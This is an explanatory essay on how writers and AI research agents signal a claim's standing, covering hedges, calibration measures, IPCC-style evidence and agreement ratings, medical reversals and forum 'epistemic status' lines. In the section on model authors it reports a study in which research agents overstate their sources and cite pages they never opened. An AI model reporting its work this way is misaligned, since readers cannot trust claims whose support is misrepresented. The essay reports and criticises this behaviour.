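# Marking claims as established, contested or speculative in AI-written research

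## Background: how writers signal how sure a claim is

People who write up research indicate how far a reader should rely on each claim. A reader takes "fertiliser run-off causes algal blooms" as settled, but leaves room for error if the writer changes "causes" to "may cause". The writer is trying to convey the claim's standing, which is how well evidence and argument support it, and how far informed people accept it, at a given date. Writers convey standing by their choice of verbs and adverbs, by explicit labels such as "established", "contested" and "speculative", and by leaving a claim unqualified.

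Language models now write literature reviews, research reports and arguments that contain all of these signals. Readers can use the signals only if they reflect the evidence, the state of expert opinion, or at least the model's own uncertainty. Otherwise, the signals just make the text look scholarly.

### Language models and research agents

A language model is a computer program that calculates the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it has an answer. Developers first train the model on a vast quantity of text, most of it written by people, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model learns the habits of human prose from this text, including scientific caution. Then people, or other models standing in for them, rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust it to produce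 more answers like the highly rated ones. So a model may write "the evidence suggests" because the evidence available to it is thin, because human papers often use the phrase at that point, or because raters liked it, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone.

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. A research agent is a language model that searches for documents, reads some of them and writes a cited report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the loop that most such agents share: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize. Asked whether reed beds protect lakes, an agent would break the question into several searches, fetch pages, note what is still missing, search again and eventually write several pages with links. Among commercial agents, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) dates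 Google's Gemini Deep Research to late 2024 and OpenAI's Deep Research to February 2025.

### Hedges, boosters, status labels and bare sentences

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "in some settings". In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, the linguist Hyland (2005) notes that researchers often write "X may cause Y" where they could have written "X causes Y". A booster strengthens the commitment. Hyland (2008), in *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge*, lists "definitely", "sure" and "prove" as examples. A status label states a claim's standing explicitly, as in "this is contested", and writers on some internet forums put one at the top of an essay. "Mark" is the collective term for all three.

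A hedge weakens a claim without giving the reason. "May" can mean that the data are sparse, that experts disagree, or only that the effect happens in some cases. For example, "Aspirin may cause stomach bleeding" is well supported, and "may" means only that it happens to some people. A label such as "contested" at least tells the reader what kind of problem the claim has.

Many sentences do not state how sure the writer is, but readers still infer a level of certainty from them. Hyland, drawing on earlier work by Greg Myers, notes that textbooks contain more unqualified assertions than research articles because textbook writers are arranging accepted knowledge and do not have to persuade sceptical colleagues. Someone who learned a subject from textbooks therefore has good reason to read an unqualified sentence as accepted fact.

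In everyday speech, too, wording affects how sure a claim sounds. Von Fintel and Gillies (2010), in *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!*, compare two answers to a question about where the keys are: "They are in the kitchen drawer" and "They must be in the kitchen drawer." The bare answer sounds surer, even though "must" ought to make the stronger claim on the standard logical account, where whatever must be so is so. Many semanticists concluded that "must" has a weaker meaning than logic gives it. Von Fintel and Gillies think it has the strong meaning and also signals that the speaker inferred the claim rather than observed it. A person watching rain pour down says "It's raining," while a person who sees only wet umbrellas can say "It must be raining." Von Fintel and Gillies (2021), in *Still going strong*, answer newer defences of the weak reading, so the dispute about meaning continues. Both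 sides accept that the bare sentence conveys more confidence.

There is some direct evidence that people read AI answers this way too. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 participants the openings of an AI's replies to trivia questions. Participants chose to rely on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on boosted ones. Some researchers also build this assumption into their measurements. Under the scoring instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a sentence with no hedge scores towards 100 on a 0-to-100 scale of expressed confidence. A model that leaves out every mark therefore still signals near certainty.

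### One passage in three versions

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose that decades of measurements on many lakes show that fertiliser run-off causes algal blooms. Four field trials have tested whether reed beds along the shore keep the run-off out of the water; two found a reduction, two found none, and specialists disagree about which pair to believe. Nobody has tested whether restoring the reeds brings trout back. A writer who hedges everything might report this as follows:

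> Fertiliser run-off may contribute to algal blooms in lakes. Reed beds along the shore might keep some of that run-off out of the water. Restoring reed beds could help trout to return.

The passage hedges every claim equally, so readers cannot tell that the first rests on decades of data and the last on no evidence. A council deciding whether to restrict fertiliser would have no more reason to act on one than on the other. Each sentence is hard to fault on its own, since run-off certainly "may" contribute to blooms.

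The fully assertive version has the same evenness at a higher volume:

> Fertiliser run-off clearly causes algal blooms in lakes. Reed beds along the shore keep that run-off out of the water. Restoring reed beds will bring the trout back.

Here the council would be right about the fertiliser, but it might also spend its budget on reeds to help the trout. The second and third sentences are overstatements, which are claims made more firmly or more broadly than the evidence supports. Only the first sentence contains a booster, but few readers would take the other two as less settled.

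In the hedged version, "may", "might" and "could" are decorative marks: they tell the reader nothing about standing, because they appear equally on strong and weak claims. A writer who marks claim by claim would produce something like this:

> Decades of measurements have established that fertiliser run-off causes algal blooms in lakes. The claim that reed beds along the shore keep that run-off out of the water is contested, because two of four field trials found a reduction and two found none. The idea that restoring reed beds would bring the trout back is speculative, since nobody has tested it.

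A reader can now rank the three claims, see why they rank as they do, and see what new evidence would change the ranking. This version has twice as many words as the assertive one. The reader still doesn't learn how large the reduction was in the two successful trials, or how likely the writer thinks the trout are to return. The reader also can't tell from the page whether the labels are correct, because a language model can write "two of four field trials" when there were six trials, or none.

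### Truth, evidence, confidence and tone

People who argue about whether a text is "too confident" often mean different things. Whether a claim is true depends only on what it says and what the world is like. For example, if someone predicts that trout will return after the reed beds are restored, and they do, the prediction was true all along, even when no evidence supported it.

Evidence strength is how much the available evidence or argument supports a claim, regardless of who states it or how sure they are. It changes when researchers publish the results of a fifth trial, even though the facts about reeds and run-off stay the same.

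A writer's confidence is how sure the writer feels, regardless of the evidence. A biologist who grew up beside the lake may feel certain about the trout without any data. For a language model, the equivalent is model confidence, which researchers usually estimate by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. Nine matching answers out of ten suggest high confidence, while ten different answers suggest a guess. A model can have high confidence by this measure and still be wrong, because it may give the same wrong answer all ten times.

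Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds to its readers. To isolate it, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instructs a scoring model to judge only tone and wording and to ignore anything it knows about whether the sentence is right. Under these instructions, even a firm statement that the available information is insufficient scores near 100.

In honest human prose, too, the certainty a writer expresses can differ from the confidence the writer has. In the 2008 paper, Hyland describes hedges as showing the confidence that a writer thinks it wise to attribute to a claim. The 2005 paper gives three motives for hedging: to state precisely what the writer knows and what the writer only infers, to limit the damage to the writer's reputation if the claim fails, and to show respect for readers, who will decide whether to accept it. Only the first motive ties the hedge to the evidence,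 and Hyland adds that it is often impossible to pin a given hedge to a single motive. A model that learned to write from such prose learned from hedges written for all three reasons.

Researchers may test whether a language model's wording matches its own confidence, whether the wording matches the evidence in the documents it read, or whether its confidence matches how often it is right. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a model that reports its confidence accurately will still mislead people when that confidence is misplaced.

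### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a writer's stated confidence and how often the claims turn out to be true. When a well-calibrated writer calls claims 70% likely, about 70% of them prove true. If only 50 of 100 such claims prove true, a writer is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if 90 do, the writer is underconfident by the same amount. A single failure shows very little, because even a well-calibrated writer should expect about three in ten of these claims to fail.

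A standard measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, which Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, use for language models. They sort answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

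ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are correct and conf(Bₘ) their average stated confidence. If a writer gives 100 claims 90% confidence and 70 prove true, the gap is 0.20. If the writer gives another 100 claims 60% confidence and 60 prove true, the gap is zero. The error across all 200 claims is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10, and a perfect score is zero. To apply this measure to hedges, words like "probably" must first be converted to numbers. Tao and colleagues asked people to score hedged sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small model to reproduce the scores.

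Marks can be well calibrated without being useful. In a field where 70% of claims hold up, someone who writes "70% likely" beside every claim has a calibration error of zero, but readers still can't tell which claims to trust. Tao and colleagues therefore also measure discriminability, or how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Both measures depend on eventually learning which claims were true. This is easy for trivia and slow for forecasts, and it may never happen for claims that rest mainly on argument and definition.

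### When the author is a model

Readers of human research have other clues to how solid a claim is. They may know the author's record, and the author has a reputation to lose by overclaiming. A weak grasp of the subject also sometimes shows in the prose. A language model can write equally smooth paragraphs from fifty good sources, one poor source or none, so smooth prose is not evidence that a claim is supported. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes agents' reports as typically fluent, well organised and full of citations, so that they read as authoritative even where they overstate their sources. One agent tested in the study opened only a minority of the pages it cited.

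The citations would help if readers followed them, but mostly they don't. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025, who clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages that showed one. Many of those visits were presumably for everyday searches, which give people little reason to read further. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), a preliminary study, is closer to research use because its 12 participants, all students, had to judge whether AI answers were accurate. Even so, the click rate was about 12% for the system whose references drew the most clicks, while satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. People report higher figures for their own habits. *Unreliable AI answers are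 ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a UK survey say they click through to links, though the survey was the project of a publishers' body with an interest in the result.

Citations may add to a text's authority even when readers don't open them. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users tended to prefer answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations were associated with higher preference almost as strongly as supporting ones. Readers who don't open the sources therefore have to rely mostly on the wording to judge which claims are solid.

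Specialists check more than this, but not reliably. In a small survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 authors said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly.

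## What "established", "contested" and "speculative" mean, and when a label informs

A claim may be uncertain because hardly anyone has studied it ("speculative") or because experts have studied it for decades and still disagree ("contested"), so these two labels and "established" don't form a single scale of certainty. A council that reads "speculative" might pay for a first trial, whereas a council that reads "contested" should find out who disagrees, and why, before it pays for another.

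### Evidence and agreement

The three labels have the following meanings here:

- A claim is established when strong evidence supports it and nearly all informed people accept it.
- A claim is contested when informed people disagree about whether it is true, and the dissenters are more than an isolated few.
- A claim is speculative when little evidence bears on it, whatever people think of it.

"Established" therefore requires both evidence and agreement, while "speculative" describes only the evidence and "contested" only the agreement. For a claim that rests mainly on argument, the strength of the arguments counts instead of evidence. A claim can also deserve two labels. If biologists had disagreed for years about whether trout would return to the lake, and nobody had tested it, the claim would be both speculative and contested. A refuted claim needs no separate label, because its denial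 is established.

| | Informed people mostly agree | Informed people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of evidence | Established: fertiliser run-off causes algal blooms | Contested: what makes copper-based superconductors work |
| Little evidence | Speculative but accepted: before 1989, that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack prevents sudden death | Speculative and contested: the trout, if biologists had quarrelled over them |

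IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, has official terms for similar combinations. A finding is "well established" when a comprehensive synthesis supports it or several independent studies agree, and "established but incomplete" when people generally agree but only a few studies exist or the studies address the question imprecisely. It is "unresolved" when several independent studies reach different conclusions, and "inconclusive" when the evidence is limited and the gaps are large. Under the stricter definition above, a finding with general agreement but only a handful of studies would not count as established, and a hurried reader of the IPBES label may well miss the words "but incomplete".

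"Unresolved" also covers a case that the three labels miss, in which many studies conflict and experts agree that nobody knows the answer yet. A writer has to explain this in a sentence, because "contested" would suggest that experts have taken opposing sides.

IPBES adapted its scheme from a paper that Moss and Schneider wrote in 2000 (CSIRO, *IPBES four-box model*). They were advising the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. They wanted to stop readers from equating "areas of slight disagreement" with "purely speculative concerns" (quoted in Moss 2011, *Reducing Doubt About Uncertainty*). The IPCC's *Working Group II* report from the same period also treats missing information and disagreement as different sources of uncertainty.

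The panel later turned the distinction into instructions. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors give a level of confidence or a probability. If only one of these holds, they give a confidence level or probability when they can, and otherwise report both ratings, as in "robust evidence, medium agreement". If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the ratings. Authors may not write "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, since a probability near 50% is a finding that needs support. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they may state the finding as plain fact, which matches how readers take an unqualified sentence.

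### Can evidence and agreement come apart?

In *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis on the IPCC's scheme, Harris doubts that the two ratings, evidence and agreement, are independent. If scientists base their views on the evidence, agreement should follow from it, so robust evidence with low agreement makes little sense. Harris thinks high agreement on limited evidence should worry readers, because something other than the evidence must have produced it. Harris also finds "agreement" ambiguous. It could mean consensus among scientists, whom the panel's authors don't poll, or consistency among published findings, which they have already counted as evidence. Harris concludes that confidence in a finding should depend on the evidence alone, with expert judgement used only to weigh that evidence.

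This seems right for readers who can weigh the evidence, but most readers of a research report can't, and the state of expert opinion is one of the few clues they have. The odd combinations also occur in practice.

Heart medicine offers an example of a claim that doctors accepted without much evidence. Premature heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. According to Japan's *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, they did this without verified evidence that the drugs prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the practice in 1989. As *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* recounts, the researchers assigned 1,498 patients to a placebo or to one of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide. They stopped after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs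 had about 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of dying. A writer in 1988 could truthfully have reported that doctors relied on these drugs, but should have labelled the claim that they saved lives "speculative".

This kind of acceptance may be common. *The reversal of cardiology practices* cites an older count in which only 11% of recommendations in the main US heart guidelines rested on the top grade of evidence and 48% on the lowest.

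Physicists who study superconductors are in the opposite position. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance once it is cold enough. In ordinary superconductors, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs that carry the current. That explanation does not account for the cuprates, copper-based compounds discovered in the 1980s that superconduct at much higher temperatures. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 180,000 papers on superconductivity for *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* and still describe a broad consensus on the mechanism as elusive. They attribute this to the kind of data available rather than a shortage of it. Many common measurements fit several rival explanations, and measurements that better distinguish between them are rarer.

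Harris could fairly reply that the evidence for any one mechanism is then not robust, however much of it there is. The amount of evidence is a poor guide to its strength. But "speculative" would still be the wrong label for a mechanism that physicists have tested for decades. A reader who sees "contested" learns that there is a large literature to consult and that it won't settle the matter.

### Whose disagreement, at what date and at what scope

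"Informed people" are those who know the relevant evidence well enough to judge it. A writer has to decide who counts as informed before looking at which side each person takes. Otherwise the writer could label any claim "established" by dismissing its critics as uninformed.

Applying this rule takes judgement that a language model may lack. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that scientists learn which colleagues to trust mostly through face-to-face contact and specialist conversation, which models have no access to. It also reports that chatbots drawing on collections of fringe science were quite easy to build. A model that judges a claim by how many of its sources support it could therefore mistake a prolific fringe for one side of a scientific dispute.

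Cheng and colleagues used citations to decide whose views to count, keeping the most-cited tenth of papers from each year between 1950 and 2025, 17,937 in all. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and specialists refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how far it supported each mechanism, guided by about 25 examples labelled by specialists. The model found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers, which supported 1.79 mechanisms on average. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), which covers the same field, relied instead on experts, who picked 1,726 papers and followed the field's history only through experimental results.

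Either method can mislead. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't distinguish citations that support a paper from those that attack it, and doesn't fully separate findings from authors' interpretations of them. A hand-picked list depends on the views of whoever picked it. Cheng and colleagues add that even they, as co-authors, would find it extremely hard to reach complete consensus on the physics.

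In their results, support for different explanations shifted as physicists discovered new materials. Explanations based on crystal vibrations dominated the early literature. After the discovery of the cuprates, support rose quickly for explanations based on magnetic fluctuations and on strong repulsion between electrons. In the early 2000s, magnesium diboride strengthened the case for crystal vibrations again. Iron-based superconductors then increased support for magnetic explanations, and from the late 2010s nickel-based and other new compounds reopened several debates.

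Some of this movement may not reflect any change of mind. A wave of papers explaining magnesium diboride by crystal vibrations would raise that mechanism's share of the whole literature, even if no cuprate specialist had changed their view. Because cuprate papers outnumber all the others, Cheng and colleagues also analyse each family of materials separately, and they find very different profiles. Physicists accept the claim "crystal vibrations cause superconductivity" for ordinary superconductors but reject it as a sufficient explanation for cuprates, so a writer has to name the material before choosing a label.

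When Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to highly cited papers and to newer techniques, support among the elemental superconductors, which are simple metals, shifted away from crystal vibrations. They suggest that this could reveal emerging reinterpretations, but it could also be an artefact of the weighting, because crystal vibrations are the textbook explanation for these metals. Their robustness checks don't settle the question. On 50 randomly chosen papers, the ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same when they reworded the prompts or used other OpenAI models. This shows that the scores are stable, but specialists might still have scored the papers differently.

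Scope causes similar trouble in medicine. CAST enrolled heart attack survivors, and flecainide's danger is established for patients like them. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* both object that the warning then spread to patients with other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, for whom there were no relevant data. Both articles take a side in the dispute, arguing for wider use of the drug. Even so, the single statement "flecainide is dangerous in heart disease" combines an established claim about some patients with an open question about others.

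### Established practices that trials overturned

If "established" claims often turn out to be false, readers have little reason to trust the label. Medicine seems to provide hundreds of examples. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam et al., 2019) found 396 practices in use that randomised trials had shown to be no better than an earlier or lesser treatment. For example, national guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. The stockings also caused more harm, with adverse events in 5% of patients who wore them and 1% of those who didn't.

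But Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they could show that people used it outside trials, whether or not there was good evidence for it. Many of these practices rested on claims that were never established in the sense used here. No one had properly tested the stockings on patients who had just had a stroke, so the claim that they worked was speculative. Padded hip protectors for elderly people had mixed results in several trials, and doctors kept prescribing them, so the claim that they worked was at best contested. Bypass surgery on a beating heart had more evidence, since patients in observational studies had done better soon after the operation. Those studies could not rule out that surgeons had chosen healthier patients for it, and later randomised trials found no advantage.

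The share of reversals varies a good deal with where researchers look:

| Source | Trials or articles testing an established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*: one leading journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues: three leading journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*: cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

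These figures don't measure how often accepted treatments fail, because researchers may prefer to test practices they already doubt, and editors may prefer surprising results. Some of the 396 reversals are also uncertain. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no systematic review.

An established claim can still turn out to be false, because "established" describes the evidence and agreement at a given date. Judging a label fairly means asking what was known when the writer chose it. The label was right if the claim had strong evidence at the time, even if a better study later overturned it, but wrong if the claim rested only on custom.

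Agreement can also lag behind the evidence after a trial. Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that practitioners give up ineffective practices slowly and with resistance. A language model learns from texts written before and after such a trial, and there may well be more of the older ones. The model could then give a claim a label that is years out of date, and the reader could not tell this from the page.

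### A test for decorative marks

Even a writer who knows the definitions may scatter the labels without regard to them. A decorative mark appears equally on strong and weak claims, and this suggests a simple test. Take a set of claims whose standing is known, remove a writer's labels, shuffle them and put them back at random. If the shuffled labels separate strong claims from weak ones as well as the originals did, the originals were decorative. In terms of probability, a set of labels is decorative when

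P(label | established) = P(label | contested) = P(label | speculative)

for every label, so that seeing the label should not change a reader's estimate of the claim's standing. The same test works for hedges and boosters.

The set has to contain both strong and weak claims. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an audit of a model's answers on contested topics, such as why Bronze Age societies collapsed, to find areas where more than 33% of the answers contain no hedge. A model that hedged every sentence would pass. To learn whether the hedges are informative, an auditor would also have to count hedges in its answers on settled topics, which the wider set of tests is meant to cover.

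### Ninety claims

An invented example shows how the test works with numbers. Experts sort 90 claims into three groups of 30. Each claim gets only one label, so they need a rule for claims that deserve two: a claim with little evidence goes under "speculative", even if people argue about it. The experts then divide the remaining claims into contested and established. A model labels the same 90 claims without seeing the experts' answers:

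| Experts' label | Model: established | Model: contested | Model: speculative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 24 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Contested | 12 | 15 | 3 | 30 |
| Speculative | 6 | 12 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 42 | 33 | 15 | 90 |

The model agrees with the experts on 24 + 15 + 12 = 51 claims, or 57%. Some of those matches would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

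κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ is the expected share if the model's 42, 33 and 15 labels were assigned at random. Because the experts gave each label to a third of the claims, random labels would match a third of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.567 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A model that labelled every claim "contested" would match the experts on 30 of the 90 claims and score 0.

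The labels in the table carry information about a claim's status. The model applies "established" to 80% of the established claims, 40% of the contested ones and 20% of the speculative ones. Shuffling the labels would produce groups this different less than once in 100,000 tries. Some labels are much more informative than others. When the model writes "speculative", the experts agree 12 times out of 15, and none of the 15 claims is established. When it writes "contested", the experts agree only 15 times out of 33, not far above the one in three a reader would expect without a label.

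Most of the errors also overstate the evidence or agreement behind a claim. 30 labels are too strong, meaning they imply evidence or agreement that doesn't exist, and 9 are too weak, meaning they deny evidence or agreement that does. Of the 42 claims the model labels "established", 24 (57%) are labeled correctly and 6 are speculative. Those 6 are probably the most harmful mistakes for a reader, but kappa gives them no more weight than any other error.

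The 57% also depends on the mix of claims. Suppose the model labels each type of claim at the same rates but works in a young field, where 10 of 90 claims are established, 40 are contested and 40 are speculative. It would label 8 + 16 + 8 = 32 claims "established", but only 8 of them (25%) would be established. So a score from one field is a poor guide to how far to trust the same model's labels in another.

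Kappa can miss information too. Suppose a model labels all the established claims correctly but always swaps "contested" and "speculative". If there are equal numbers of each kind of claim, its kappa is 0, although a reader who knew about the swap could recover the standing of every claim from the labels.

All of these figures depend on the experts' sorting being correct, but other experts might sort the claims differently. If a second panel matched the first on only 70 of the 90 claims, some of the model's "errors" would be reasonable opinions. The reference may also be out of date. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) takes its reference verdicts from curated databases and warns that they can inherit the databases' gaps and delays. A model could therefore be marked wrong for an answer correctly based on a decisive trial published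 last month.

A model can also reach the right label for a bad reason. If it called every claim about fish "speculative", it would label the trout claim correctly, and this would count as a success in the 90-claim table. A tester could detect the problem by giving the model a convincing report of a large trout trial and asking for the label again. A model that based its labels on evidence would change its answer.

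## The "epistemic status" line on forums and blogs

Some writers open an essay with a line that begins "Epistemic status:" to tell readers how seriously to take the essay. ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".) Bloggers started the convention, and forum users have argued about it for years, mostly over problems that get worse when a language model writes the line.

### From one blogger's tags to a forum habit

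*Epistemic State* (muflax, 2011) explains the tags that the blogger muflax added to each text to show whether muflax still believed it, partly believed it or had never believed it. The page itself is tagged "believed". Muflax added the tags because some old posts no longer matched muflax's beliefs. Deleting them seemed a waste, but without a note readers might think muflax still endorsed them.

The essayist Gwern Branwen borrowed the idea and credits muflax in *About This Website*. Gwern replaced the belief tags with eight words running from "certain" to "impossible", adapted from a list of probability terms. A separate tag records how complete a page is, from "notes" through "draft" and "in progress" to "finished", and another ranks the topic's importance from 0 to 10. A page can therefore be both "finished" and "unlikely", when Gwern has thoroughly worked through an idea that is probably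 wrong. The confidence tag is less clear because Gwern uses it for how well supported an essay is "or how likely it is the overall ideas are right", and these can differ. An untested idea, for example, may still be probably right.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replaced the fixed words with whatever seemed apt, from "total conjecture" to "pretty good, but I make no claim this is original". This looser version spread to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and to the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. It also appears on the Alignment Forum, which is for research on making AI safe and shares its posts with LessWrong. Raemon (2016), in *Epistemic Effort*, was pleased that the habit had reached a "critical mass of adoption" on LessWrong. People also copied it to personal sites. Chris Krycho's *Epistemic Status*,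 which is marked "extremely confident", announces that the author's website now supports such lines.

### What the lines report

Real status lines contain quite different kinds of information:

| Status line | Where it appeared | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| "total conjecture" | Slate Star Codex | Confidence |
| "I make no claim this is original" | Slate Star Codex | Originality |
| "Thought seriously for 5 minutes about it" | LessWrong | Effort |
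| "Uses one small random sample and one hard data source" | Effective Altruism Forum | Type of support |
| "in progress" | Gwern's site | Completeness |
| "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship" | Effective Altruism Forum | Possible bias |

Only the first of these states how sure the author is. The others help readers form their own estimate, which some forum users think is the purpose of a status line. They consider "It's written in a textbook" a perfectly good epistemic status, even though it omits the author's confidence. One LessWrong user defended this view by citing a status line in which a junior security consultant explained that the post drew on five projects for different clients, so readers could decide how far to generalise. Another user replied that most published examples, including the consultant's, also mention confidence or uncertainty, and that a good status line should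 include both the basis for the claims and the author's confidence in them.

The second user seems right, because the two kinds of information help different readers. Someone who knows the security business can learn a lot from "five projects", but an outsider can't and may need the author's own estimate. However, "65% confident" is useful on its own only if the reader knows how well calibrated the author is, and forum readers rarely have a track record to check.

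### The 2018 proposal for a built-in field

By 2018 the lines varied so much that even regular readers could struggle to interpret them. Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed building the line into LessWrong as a multiple-choice field. Authors could leave it empty or choose "Exploratory", "My Best Guess" or "Authoritative", and could add their own comment.

A user called quanticle supported the idea only if authors had to choose from the list. Quanticle argued that the line was originally meant to let people use standard words to compare how confident they were. Free text had turned it into a place for authors to show off their wit, and quanticle mostly ignored it. With fixed categories, readers could compare articles and the software could filter them.

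Vladimir Nesov objected that a fixed list loses nuance, like a multiple-choice test in which every option is slightly wrong. Adam Zerner thought even vague free text was informative. For example, "Casual" suggests that the author did little research and isn't very sure. Said Achmiz answered that such inferences depend on shared culture, and reported often lacking the necessary background despite years of reading the site. Newcomers presumably have more trouble.

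Gordon Seidoh Worley wanted authors to drop the line, learn to write better and put their caveats in the body. Raemon replied that the blogger Sarah Constantin had written a post in a much more confident tone than she felt. When readers complained, she explained that she found it harder to think while adjusting her words to sound suitably modest. A separate line would let authors like her draft freely and state their confidence afterwards. Worley had the opposite experience, and worked out what a belief was by looking for words that matched its strength.

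This disagreement may just reflect differences in how people write. But caveats in the body help readers by appearing next to the claims they qualify. With Constantin's method, the text is written confidently and the label expresses the doubt, so readers have to apply the label to each sentence themselves.

Another commenter, ESRogs, asked whether anyone had tried the proposed labels on a sample of existing posts. Raemon hadn't, but agreed it was a good idea. Such a trial could have shown whether two people would choose the same label for the same post. Without that evidence, it's hard to know whether labels from a fixed list would have been easier to compare than free text.

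### Reporting effort instead of confidence

Raemon had already suggested in 2016 that authors instead report the steps they took to check an idea. The examples in *Epistemic Effort* start with having "thought about it musingly" and setting a five-minute timer to look for flaws. Later examples include discussing the idea with others, reviewing the literature and running a randomised trial. Raemon hoped that seeing these steps listed would also encourage authors to check their ideas more thoroughly.

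Effort is easier to report honestly than confidence, because authors can remember whether they did a literature review. But it's an imperfect guide to quality. One commenter said that five minutes' thought about economics by Robin Hanson, an economist well known on the forum, would probably be worth more than five hours' work by an average undergraduate. Another argued that the list confuses hard thinking with testing, since people can spend weeks on an elaborate theory without testing it. Raemon also predicted that some authors would make a token effort, such as trying something on a couple of people and calling it a randomised trial.

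The commenter abramdemski planned to combine the two approaches by opening with a word such as "confident" or "speculative" and then describing the work behind it. This is probably the most useful form of the line, because readers see the author's own assessment and can question it using the description of the work.

### One line for many claims

Even a careful status line applies to the whole essay, and most essays contain some claims that are much better supported than others. If the essay on lakes and fertiliser had opened with "moderately confident", the line would have understated the evidence that run-off causes blooms and overstated the evidence for the claim about trout.

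Stating confidence as a single number doesn't help much, because readers can't tell what the number refers to. Suppose an essay makes five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An author who writes "60% confident" might mean this, or might mean that each claim is only 60% likely to be true. The number is also ambiguous when the essay is about probabilities. If the essay argues that a 1% chance of preventing a disaster justifies a large expense, "60% confident" could apply to the 1% estimate, the value of preventing the disaster or the recommendation to spend the money.

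Some authors avoid this by writing a longer line. Devon Zuegel's *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018) opens by stating high confidence about the author's own experience and "mid-high confidence that it generalizes to others'". This works for an essay with two main claims but would be unwieldy for one with twenty.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked for more in its guidance on what it calls reasoning transparency. Muehlhauser (2017) advises writers to open with a linked summary, identify the considerations that matter most, and indicate throughout how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. The aim is to help readers work out how they should change their own views.

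Muehlhauser lists 17 kinds of support for a claim, along with combinations of them. They include careful examination of studies the writer is qualified to assess, a shallow skim of studies the writer can barely assess, expert opinion, a simple argument that seems robust, and a source the writer has forgotten but remembers as trustworthy. A few words are often enough to tell readers what kind of support a claim has. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser introduced a claim about a sleep-tracking method with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", a phrase that would rarely appear in a scientific paper. Muehlhauser recommends more precision for more important claims. The insomnia report describes its list of about 70 systematic reviews as fairly complete, with a footnote giving Muehlhauser's 70% confidence that it missed fewer than five that met certain criteria.

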